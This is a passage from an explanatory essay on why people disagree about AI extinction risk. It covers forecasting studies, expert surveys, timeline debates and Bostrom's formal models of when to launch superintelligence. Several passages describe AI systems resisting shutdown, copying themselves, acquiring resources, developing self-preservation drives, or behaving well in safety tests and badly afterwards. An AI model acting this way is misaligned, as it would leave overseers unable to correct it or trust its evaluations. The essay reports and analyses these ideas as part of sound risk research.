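Even the fall from 25 to 20 had little to do with the sceptics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three cited the policy response to AI, which had picked up after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. One had learned more about how often other species survived the arrival of humans, one now thought AI was more likely to take over than to cause a catastrophe as the study defined it, and one gave no reason.

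Ignorance of the other side's case can't be the main cause of a gap this wide, although critics suggested after the tournament that superforecasters didn't know the case for concern. When participants in this study listed the best arguments on each side at the end, the sceptics' reasons to worry closely matched the concerned group's own, and the concerned group's reasons not to worry closely matched the sceptics'. Some participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument without understanding it well.

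#### The search for a question that would settle it

The organisers wanted to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds, that could be answered by 2030. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example of a perfect crux, Alice gives extinction from AI a 1 percent chance and Bob gives it 40 percent. Both think extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, so their disagreement will be resolved in 2030.

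Participants and organisers thought of about 250 candidate questions and made forecasts on the most promising. None was nearly as good as Alice and Bob's. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5 percent.

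| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned / sceptics | Concerned estimate if it does | Sceptics' estimate if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| The median tournament superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% | 1% |
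| Experts chosen by the concerned group endorse a solution to alignment in principle | 5% / 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% | 0.20% |

If testers do find those abilities, the median sceptic will become ten times as worried but will still be 24 points below the median concerned participant. A solution to alignment would remove nearly all of the concerned group's fear but wouldn't reassure the sceptics, because they never thought humanity's survival depended on solving it. Each group also said it would learn a lot from people like its own members changing their minds. That can be sensible, since trusted colleagues usually change their minds for a reason, but it also means that each group is partly waiting for its own members to change their minds.

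There is a mathematical limit on how much any near-term question could have moved the sceptics. A person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1 percent thinks there is a probability *p* of later holding an estimate of at least 1 percent. Then

*p* × 1% ≤ 0.1%, so *p* ≤ 10%

A sceptic who thought such a change of mind was more likely than that would have to raise their estimate now. So the studies could not have found a question that both sides expected to persuade the sceptics, but they could have found one like Alice and Bob's, where each side expects the other to lose.

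Several popular topics turned out not to matter. The median member of each group would not change their estimate of the risk if the US economy grew by 4 percent a year until 2030, or if the US government required companies to test AI systems before deployment.

#### What remained

Both groups expected this century to bring powerful AI, which they defined as AI that outperforms people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. The sceptics gave it a 90 percent chance by 2100, and the concerned group gave it 88 percent. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

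They disagreed mostly about those four centuries. Some sceptics thought that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that many less common tasks would still require humans. They also expected society to respond to early warnings, and thought killing everyone would be very hard. That last point explains less of the disagreement than it might seem to. When both groups were asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics still gave only a 1 percent chance, and the concerned group gave 32 percent.

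The groups nearly agreed about the risk over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group a 40 percent chance, that AI would cause at least one of several bad outcomes, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low human well-being. Part of their dispute about this century is therefore about how fast powerful AI would overturn the world, rather than when AGI will arrive. The sceptics expect powerful AI about as confidently as the concerned group does, but they expect its effects to take far longer.

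Rosenberg and colleagues trace this to different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps, while the sceptics wanted to see the danger demonstrated. Both approaches are defensible. Long chains of plausible reasoning often go wrong, but if people wait for human extinction to be demonstrated, it will be too late to prevent it.

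The study's numbers can't be generalised to all sceptics or all worried people, because the organisers chose the 22 participants for their disagreement. The study's definition of catastrophe also excludes a permanent AI takeover that leaves most people alive. One reader of the institute's summary, whose risk estimates were otherwise close to the concerned group's, thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and found the focus on extinction misleading.

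Some sceptics who gave low estimates were still worried about the risk. One said that "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought policies should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity was 1 percent or 25 percent.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Most AI researchers have not spent 80 hours on these arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, to find out how well they knew the ideas behind concerns about existential risk. Field defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

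The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. They generally wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and gave safety research a higher priority.

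These are tendencies, and many respondents didn't fit neatly into either cluster. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate such risks. These views are compatible, since people can overstate a risk that still deserves attention, and at least a fifth of respondents must have held both.

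Instrumental convergence is the idea that most clearly divides the two views. It is the hypothesis that sufficiently capable agents will tend to seek resources and resist shutdown whatever their final goals are. For example, an AI trying to cure a disease and an AI trying to win at chess have unrelated final goals, but both would do better with more computing power, and neither can succeed after someone switches it off. If the hypothesis is true, an AI can be dangerous without being malicious. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will see no reason to worry about this, because tools don't pursue goals.

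In Field's survey, 21 percent of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, about 16 percent knew a little about it, and 63 percent had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The abstract says that only 21 percent had heard of it, which is too low. People who knew the term were less likely to think that future AIs will be tools without goals (29 percent agreed, against 41 percent of the rest). The better people knew it, the less they tended to think that warnings of catastrophe are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Familiarity therefore explained about 5 percent of the variation (the square of the correlation), roughly as little as timelines explained at the Summit.

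#### Does unfamiliarity cause low concern?

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, teaching people the arguments should make them more worried. Field tested this by giving each respondent one of four short readings at random. Three of them, including an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, warned of dangers from advanced technology. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to rule out chance.

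This is weak evidence against Field's suggestion. Eighty-seven people finished the readings, roughly 22 for each text, so the experiment would easily miss a modest effect. The readings took about five minutes, which might be too short to teach an unfamiliar idea well.

The adversarial collaboration is a better test in one respect, because its sceptics studied the arguments for two months and could explain instrumental convergence. They ended at 0.12 percent, so knowing the case for concern evidently doesn't make everyone concerned. However, the institute had chosen these sceptics because they still gave low estimates after a long tournament. This excluded anyone the arguments had persuaded on first hearing, so the result is little evidence of how a typical researcher who has never come across the arguments would respond to them.

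Worrying about AI could also lead people to read more about it, and some worried people make a career of it. Safety researchers were 9 percent of Field's sample, or about ten people. If all of them knew instrumental convergence well, they made up over two-fifths of those who did, so comparing people who knew the term with people who didn't would largely mean comparing safety researchers with everyone else.

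Another result counts against unfamiliarity as the main cause. Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, though far fewer knew the technical name for the idea, so many had apparently reached it without reading the literature. Probably some people are unconcerned because nobody has shown them the argument, while lack of concern keeps others from looking for it. Separating the two effects would require randomly assigning researchers to a long course on the subject and following them for a year or more.

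### Why some people expect AGI soon

Forty-two percent of Field's respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Whether they are right depends largely on what happens when AI becomes good at AI research.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, expects AI to speed up AI research. AI systems write code and design experiments that help produce better systems, which then do the next round of research faster. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

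A simplified calculation shows why. (The numbers are invented.) Suppose it takes one year to double the speed of AI research, and each further doubling requires *k* times as much work as the one before. Since research now goes twice as fast, the second doubling takes *k*/2 years, the third (*k*/2)² years, and so on. If *k* is 1.5, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and the total can never exceed

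1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + … = 4 years

Physical limits would stop the doublings long before their number became infinite, but a great many could happen in those four years. If *k* is 2.5, each doubling takes 25 percent longer than the last, and progress slows even though machines are doing the research. So people who agree that AI will automate AI research can still disagree by decades about what follows.

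Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two of the founders of the automation start-up Mechanize, expect bottlenecks. In April 2025 Erdil said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected AI able to do everything a remote worker can do "around 2045". Besiroglu suggested taking five years, or 20 percent, off Erdil's predictions. Erdil's date is later than is typical of forecasts in San Francisco, but it falls between the 2042 of the AI Impacts survey and the 2050 of the LEAP panel, though all three used different definitions.

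Another invented example illustrates their objection. Suppose half the time needed for a research result goes on thinking and programming, and the other half on waiting for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips. An AI that did all the thinking and programming instantly would only double the pace of research. Going faster would require more chips, and building those takes factories, power stations and a lot of work that programmers can't do. On this view, AI has to automate a broad range of jobs, not just research, before growth becomes explosive.

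Supporters of short timelines can reply that a vast number of tireless AI researchers would find ways to learn more from each experiment or to run smaller ones. How much they could gain this way is an empirical question, and experience with human researchers may be a poor guide to the answer.

People with much the same data also disagree about timelines. In March 2025 Erdil debated Matthew Barnett on a podcast from the research organisation Epoch AI, and *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, a post introducing the episode, presents the dispute as one within Epoch's own research team. Erdil was also the first author of Epoch's model of automation, which centres on computing power, so he knew the trends that lead other people to expect AGI within a few years.

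### How the forecasts have turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the 2022 predictions. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress.

| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
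|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the superforecasters' median date for an AI to win Olympiad gold had been 2035, and the experts' had been 2030. The forecasters expected much more progress than there was on cheap hydrogen and on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

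These results count against anyone who expected AI to improve slowly, but they are less of a problem for Erdil and Besiroglu, who can accept that AI wins medals at mathematics and still say that doing an entire remote job, with all its odd tasks, is much harder. A forecast of 2045 is also nearly impossible to refute by 2026, which protects it from criticism but also makes it hard to test. Evidence against it would be AI taking over whole occupations quickly, or AI research accelerating without a matching increase in chips.

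The AI Futures Project's forecasts are easier to check because *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI automates AI research and superintelligence follows within a few years of publication. Progress has been slower than the scenario predicted, and forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus have also moved their AGI dates later. Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast gave superintelligence only a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027, which puts the pace in the scenario's title at the fast end of what might happen.

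AI progressed faster than people who spent months on the question in 2022 had forecast, but slower than in a scenario that alarmed many readers in 2025. Both results are compatible with rapid progress, because AI can fall behind an extremely ambitious timetable and still be ahead of other forecasts.

#### Why this does not settle the risk

The AI experts were more worried than the superforecasters and less wrong about AI progress, but the institute's data give little reason to think they are more likely to be right about extinction. Across the whole tournament, people's accuracy on the questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Individual forecasters in both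 groups did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends.

That comparison has its own weakness, because most of the 38 questions were not about AI benchmarks. A person might predict AI well and hydrogen prices badly, and the overall score would hide it. But there's a more basic reason why accuracy about capabilities tells us little about who is right on risk. As with Ord's figure, a risk estimate for the century combines the chance that powerful AI arrives with the danger if it does. Benchmark results bear mostly on the chance of arrival, which the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already put at 90 percent. If fast progress convinced them that powerful AI was certain, and nothing else changed, their estimate would go from 0.12 percent to

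0.12% ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.13%

An early arrival might matter more than this suggests, since it would leave less time to prepare and more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. Still, a sceptic would have to think powerful AI far more dangerous than they do now to get near 20 percent. The danger depends on whether AI systems develop dangerous goals, whether people notice in time, and whether people can then stop them. A mathematics medal is not much evidence about any of these. Tests of whether AI systems copy themselves or evade shutdown are better evidence, and the sceptics agreed that finding such behaviour would raise their estimate tenfold.

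## Formal models of when faster development is worth the risk

Suppose two people agree that superintelligent AI launched today would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. They could still disagree about whether to speed up its development. One might expect safety research to reduce the risk faster than the other does, or only one might count people who have not been born. Formal models can show how much each of these differences matters, though most of their inputs are guesses.

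In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the good of people who exist or will exist regardless of our choice. He narrows this group to people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, so he compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. An impersonal view also counts the good of people who will exist only if humanity survives. On that view, extinction is far worse than eight billion deaths, because it also prevents every later life. Much of Bostrom's earlier work took the impersonal view, but he leaves it out of this paper.

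### Launch now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Let *p* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises the average person's life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × years of life with AI > years of life without AI

The highest risk at which this holds, *p*\*, is therefore

*p*\* = 1 − (years without AI ÷ years with AI)

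For the years without AI, Bostrom uses 40, roughly the gap between global life expectancy and the median age of people alive today. For the years with AI, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live for about 1,400 years on average, so

*p*\* = 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97

When a reader took this to mean that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, Bostrom replied that saying so would be highly misleading. The calculation shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under the given assumptions. The paper warns that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

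The 97 percent threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. The 97 percent also depends on valuing a year of life in the 31st century as much as one now. Bostrom's later models include a discount rate of 3 percent a year, which makes 1,400 years worth about 33 present years and 40 years worth about 18. The threshold is then 44 percent.

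Nor does the formula show who gets the extra years. Suppose a launch that went well gave 1,400 years to one person in a hundred and left everyone else with 40. The average would rise to 53.6 years, and the threshold would be

1 − 40/53.6 ≈ 0.25

So by this measure, it would be worth taking a 25 percent chance of killing everyone to give 1 percent of people very long lives. Hardly anyone would accept that, which is a good reason not to treat average life expectancy as all that matters, even on a person-affecting view.

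The *p* in these calculations is the chance of extinction or, more generally, the share of people Bostrom expects a launch to kill. It excludes an AI takeover that leaves everyone alive, so comparing a published p(doom) with his threshold can be misleading. Of Christiano's estimates, the 20 percent chance that most humans die is closer to what Bostrom's calculation requires, and the 46 percent chance of a ruined future is closer to what an impersonal calculation requires. The same person may therefore need a different *p* for each view.

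### Waiting for a safer launch

In practice people can also launch later, when safety research has made the technology less dangerous. But some people alive today will die in the meantime.

Let *m* be the chance that a person dies in the coming year, and let *p*′ be what the risk of a launch will be a year from now. If the launch happens today, a person's chance of surviving it is 1 − *p*. If it happens next year, they have to survive both the year and the launch, and their chance is (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*′). Waiting is better if the second number is larger, and for small values of *m* this is very nearly the same as

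*p* − *p*′ > (1 − *p*) × *m*

Waiting a year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than the chance of a successful launch, 1 − *p*, multiplied by the yearly death rate. The death rate is multiplied by 1 − *p* because people who die while waiting lose the long life only if the launch would have worked.

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is roughly 0.8 percent of the world's population. With a risk of 20 percent,

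(1 − 0.20) × 0.8% = 0.64%

so waiting pays if the risk falls by more than 0.64 percentage points in the year.

This rule ignores the year of ordinary life people enjoy while waiting, which is worth about one part in 1,400 and lowers the threshold by 0.07 percentage points. It also compares today only with next year, but a ten-year programme of safety research might bring a large benefit even if a one-year wait brought little. The rule leaves out discounting, the quality of life after AI, and risks of mass death from causes other than AI.

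Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, much higher than the actual 0.8 percent, because a constant rate of one in 40 gives an average of 40 remaining years. This would raise the drop in risk needed to justify a year's wait to 2 percentage points, or 1.93 after allowing for the ordinary year spent waiting. If the risk is 20 percent today and will be 19 percent next year, waiting is better at the actual death rate, but launching is better at Bostrom's.

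For a short delay, the lower rate is more accurate because most people alive today are not close to death. It becomes less accurate as the delay gets longer and those people age. Bostrom's constant rate therefore overstates the harm of waiting a year or two, which matters because in many of his results the best choice is no delay or a short one.

People also differ widely from the average. For an elderly person with a 10 percent chance of dying this year, and with *p* still at 20 percent, waiting a year is worthwhile only if the risk falls by about 8 points. For a young adult whose chance of dying is 0.1 percent, almost any fall is enough. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. If policymakers give extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of fairness require, he thinks the best launch date is even earlier.

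Bostrom considers one view of fairness that would favor a later launch of superintelligence. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living well beyond 70 adds little, so the young have the most to lose from a reckless launch and the old have little to gain. He rejects this view because people may associate extra years with the illness and loneliness of old age, which he assumes superintelligence would remove.

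#### How long to wait

Bostrom turns the one-year comparison into a formula for the best delay. He assumes that safety research reduces the risk by the same proportion every year. If the risk today is *p*₀, the best delay in years is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀ (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (0.025), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (0.0007), and *r* measures the speed of safety progress. A fall of 10 percent a year, for instance, gives an *r* of about 0.105. If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The formula gives these delays:

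| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31.4 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

The percentages along the top are proportions of the remaining risk, so a 10 percent fall reduces a 50 percent risk to 45 percent. Fast progress shortens the wait because the work is soon done. Slow progress can also favour an early launch, because people would die while waiting for little improvement. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the best course in this model is to launch immediately, despite the 50 percent chance that everyone dies.

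A reader who programmed the model pointed out how much risk remains at the recommended launch date. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best delay is just under nine years, when the risk is still 32 percent. Life expectancy at the outset is 774 years. That figure averages the lifespans of people who die waiting, those of everyone still alive if the launch kills them (a 32 percent chance), and their very long lifespans if it works.

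Assuming a better future changes these results only slightly. When the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the model favours an immediate launch at any risk below 18.6 percent. If life after superintelligence were infinitely good, that threshold would rise only to 19.2 percent. Once that life is assumed to be very good, the choice depends almost entirely on the chance of living to see it, and making it better still doesn't change that chance.

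Discounting can move the date earlier or later. If life after AI is longer but no better year by year, a 3 percent discount rate lowers the 18.6 percent to about 15 percent, because the extra centuries lie far in the future. If the future is infinitely good, the same discount rate raises the threshold from 19 percent to 34 percent, because impatient people want the better life to start sooner.

### Counting the people who might never exist

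On the impersonal view, the ordinary death rate drops out of the rule. A person who dies next year is a loss, but humanity and its future survive. What could destroy them during a delay is a different existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic that superintelligence would have prevented. If *x* is the yearly chance of one, waiting a year pays when

*p* − *p*′ > (1 − *p*) × *x*

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, provides numbers for this comparison, most of them from Ord's *The Precipice*. He separates dangers other than AI into two kinds. State risks build up for as long as humanity stays vulnerable to them. Examples are asteroids, nuclear war and climate change, which together come to about 0.003 percent a year. Step risks come with a particular event, such as the invention of a new weapon. By Ord's estimates, the step risks other than AI add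 up to about 8 percent this century, mostly from engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies.

If we spread the 8 percent evenly over the century and add the state risks, *x* is a little over 0.08 percent a year. For a *p* of 20 percent,

(1 − 0.20) × 0.086% ≈ 0.07%

The threshold is about 0.07 percentage points, roughly a ninth of the 0.64 points on the person-affecting view. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research reduces the risk from AI by about 1 percentage point, which is well above that threshold.

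The argument depends mostly on that guess. McAleese put the risk of an AI launched in 2022 at 50 percent, reasoning that it had to lie between Ord's 10 percent, which assumes a lot of future safety work, and the roughly 90 percent he thought possible with none. A fall of 1 percentage point a year would then solve the problem in about 50 years. He calls his estimates very uncertain but argues that accuracy within a factor of ten is enough, since existential risks differ by far more than that. This is correct when the comparison is with state risks alone, but if the guess were ten times too high, the true gain would be 0.1 points, only just above the 0.07 for all the risks together.

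Spreading step risks evenly over time is also a simplification. A year's delay adds almost nothing to the danger from a new kind of biotechnology if nobody is about to invent it, but could expose humanity to the whole risk if someone will invent it next year. The best impersonal argument for speed is therefore that superintelligence, if built first, could manage the dangerous technologies that follow. McAleese objects that this leaves less time for alignment research, and he would prefer to slow the other dangerous technologies too. Slowing them may be very hard in practice.

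Suppose the two people who both put the risk at 20 percent expect it to fall to 19.7 percent next year. The one who cares about existing people should want to launch, because the fall of 0.3 points is less than 0.64. The one who counts future people should want to wait, because the fall is more than 0.07. They agree on the facts and differ only in their ethics. Two people who both take the person-affecting view can also disagree. If one expects the risk to fall by 0.3 points and the other expects it to fall by 1 point, only the second should want to wait.

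### Growth against extinction

Bostrom summarises a related 2024 model by the economist Charles (Chad) Jones, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant chance of causing extinction each year. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

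A simple version shows why. (The numbers are for illustration.) Suppose consumption grows by 10 percent a year while the AI runs, and each year carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. When the planner switches it off, both the growth and the risk stop. Running it a little longer is worthwhile as long as the gain from growth exceeds the expected loss of life. This holds while

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < 10% ÷ 1% = 10

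where both are in money. Say the ratio is 6 today, so that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. As they get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption, and once the ratio reaches 10 the planner should stop.

How long that takes depends on the curvature of the utility function. With logarithmic utility, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. The ratio reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent risk of extinction. If doubling consumption instead cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, the ratio reaches 10 after consumption has grown by 57 percent. The planner then stops after four and a half years, at a cumulative extinction risk of about 4 percent.

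People who agree on how much growth AI would bring and how dangerous it is can still disagree about whether to accept a 33 percent risk or only a 4 percent risk, because they disagree about how much a rich person gains from becoming richer.

According to Bostrom, the tolerable risk in Jones's model rises greatly if AI also reduces death rates. This makes sense because an extra healthy year can still be worth a lot to a rich person, even though another luxury may be worth little. The case for taking large risks is therefore much stronger if AI will cure ageing than if it will only make people richer, but anyone who makes the medical argument has to defend the forecast that AI will deliver those medical gains.

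Bostrom also allows for curvature in years of life, though much less. His medium setting comes from studies of how people value longer lives. Someone with those preferences would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, but would accept it if the prize were a little over two and a half times their remaining years. A person expecting to live another 40 years would accept a 50% chance of immediate death for a 50% chance of living another 102. Many people would surely refuse. The studies could be right about ordinary medical choices and still be a poor guide to a gamble like this.

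In a 2020 model that Bostrom also summarizes, Leopold Aschenbrenner gives an argument for faster growth that does not depend on people living longer. Humanity may already be advanced enough to build technologies that could destroy it, but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth would increase the danger at first but shorten the dangerous period, which could raise the long-run chance of survival.

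### Hurrying to AGI and then pausing

The models so far assume that safety research progresses at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help them. The most useful work might take weeks or months, and fast progress might continue for another year or so before the easier problems run out.

In his scenarios, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent at first, then 25 percent, then 5 or 10 percent, and finally 2 percent. If the first stage lasts three months and the second a year, a 20 percent risk would fall to about 15 percent and then to about 11 percent. At 5 percent a year, another year of waiting would then reduce the risk by just over half a percentage point. On the person-affecting view, that is too little to justify waiting, whether the death rate is 0.8 or 2.5 percent. On the impersonal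 view, the reduction is still about seven times what is needed, so the pause should continue.

Bostrom also lets the decision-maker speed up the development of AGI. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI sooner than the default and then pause before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one, AGI would arrive after five years by default, but the best plan is to launch after 1.3 years.

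This is the most direct argument in any of these models for doing capabilities work out of concern for people's lives, but it works only if the pause actually happens. Suppose AGI is five years away, a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk, and safety research reduces this by 5 percent a year until AGI arrives. The alternatives, using the same fifteen-month pause as before, are:

| Plan | Time until launch | Risk at launch |
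|---|---|---|
| Hurry, then pause | 15 months | 11% |
| Hurry, with no pause | Immediate | 20% |
| Don't hurry, with no pause | 5 years | 15% |
| Don't hurry, then pause | 6¼ years | 9% |

The example assumes, unrealistically, that hurrying could produce AGI today. Hurrying and then pausing is faster and safer than taking five years and launching immediately, but hurrying without pausing is the most dangerous plan. Someone who speeds up AI for this reason needs some confidence that the developers will pause later, when they have a finished product and competitors are close behind.

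Bostrom most favours having the leading developer use up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he says that it is unclear who leads, and that any lead amounts to a few months. A government could order a longer pause, but that might drive the work into military projects or less scrupulous countries. An international ban could avoid some of that, but it might become permanent.

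A pause could also create an overhang, an accumulation of unused computing power and better algorithms that allows a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. McAleese raises a different concern, that cheap hardware would let more organisations build superintelligence, including some too poor to afford a safety team.

#### Launching when the tests are good enough

A fixed date makes less sense if people can learn how dangerous the system is. In one of Bostrom's models the decision-maker starts out thinking that the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, which average 50 percent. The system then takes a series of tests, and its chance of failing each one equals its true risk. After one pass, the average estimate falls from 50 percent to about 20. After one failure it rises to about 80. (This leaves out safety progress between tests.)

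The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing tests and to keep working on it if it keeps failing. But the model assumes that a dangerous system cannot behave well during a test and badly afterwards. A system that could do so would pass more often than it should, and the decision-maker would launch too early. Bostrom adds that tests have value only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

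### Objections to Bostrom's paper

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Bostrom compares superintelligence to surgery, but patients decide for themselves whether to have an operation. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he suggests requiring consent from a solid majority of the world's population. A reader of the paper similarly complained that a utilitarian planner chooses when the patient should have surgery, regardless of the patient's wishes.

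Bostrom replied to that reader that the outcome probably won't come from a morally ideal or fully legitimate process anyway, so the practical question is how different people might want to nudge it. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection. Consent could be one of the things worth nudging towards, and a developer isn't entitled to make an illegitimate decision just because they expect others to.

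Haggstrom also thinks most people's preferences differ greatly from those in the models. He suggests that an ordinary person would not accept a 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but other readers also noticed how little interest most societies take in extending life. People can also want to live without wanting to gamble their families' lives on living longer.

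Some people might also want their children to grow up in a world they recognise. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, but only among people who are already alive. He thinks a grandparent's wish to protect a grandchild favours delay, while the grandchild's wish to save the grandparent favours speed, and that the two roughly cancel.

#### Leaving out future people

The most common complaint was about the person-affecting view itself. Bostrom had told an earlier commenter that he would not argue that this view is correct, or that he would endorse it after considering everything. He thinks it might be one part of a more complex ethics, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies separately. One critic quoted this and objected that the paper still treats the view as a reasonable basis for society's decisions. The critic compared this to asking what someone should do if they wanted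 to avoid death and did not mind killing other people. Bostrom then argued that governments act more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out.

The critic is right about the difference, and even a modest concern for the future can justify waiting much longer than the person-affecting results suggest. One reader proposed assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, then by Bostrom's formula that sacrifice would extend the best delay from about 9 years to about 22, and reduce the risk at launch from 32 percent to 16.

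Another reader started from Bostrom's remark that *p* can be the fraction of people a launch kills. In the models, a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is equivalent to certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. The reader argued that anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer the second option, because humanity would survive. Since the second option is plainly monstrous, the reader concluded that the first must be even worse.

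Bostrom gave two replies. The first is that deliberately killing a randomly chosen part of humanity may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match. The second is that some people object to unequal outcomes, which only the second deal produces. The second reply is somewhat persuasive. The first reply is more persuasive for a bystander than for a developer, because someone who launches a system they believe may kill everyone is doing more than allowing progress to continue.

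Haggstrom expected Bostrom to reply that he was only calculating what one view implies. Haggstrom calls this a motte-and-bailey, in which a writer suggests a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here would be that humanity should hurry. A reader of the paper predicted that people would quote it this way, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible and said he wasn't particularly good at staying on message.

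The paper has "Existing People" in its title, and Bostrom states his assumptions near the start, but he sometimes leaves them out when he states his conclusions. For example, he says without qualification that surgery, not Russian roulette, is the appropriate comparison. On an impersonal view, he would first have to show that a successful launch is worth risking all future generations.

#### Other ways to stay alive

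Several readers objected that the models largely ignore other ways of extending life. If people have a fair chance of curing ageing without superintelligence, a long delay would no longer mean that most of them die. Bostrom does model a sharp fall in death rates, and agrees that it could favour waiting much longer. For instance, if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so it doesn't affect his main results.

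Readers also pointed out that some futures could be worse than death. One worried about an AI that obeys a few powerful people who keep everyone else in permanent servitude. In Bostrom's models, the worst result of a launch is that everyone dies, which counts as zero further years of life. Any chance of something worse would lower the acceptable risk of a launch. If safety research also made misuse less likely, that would be another reason to wait.

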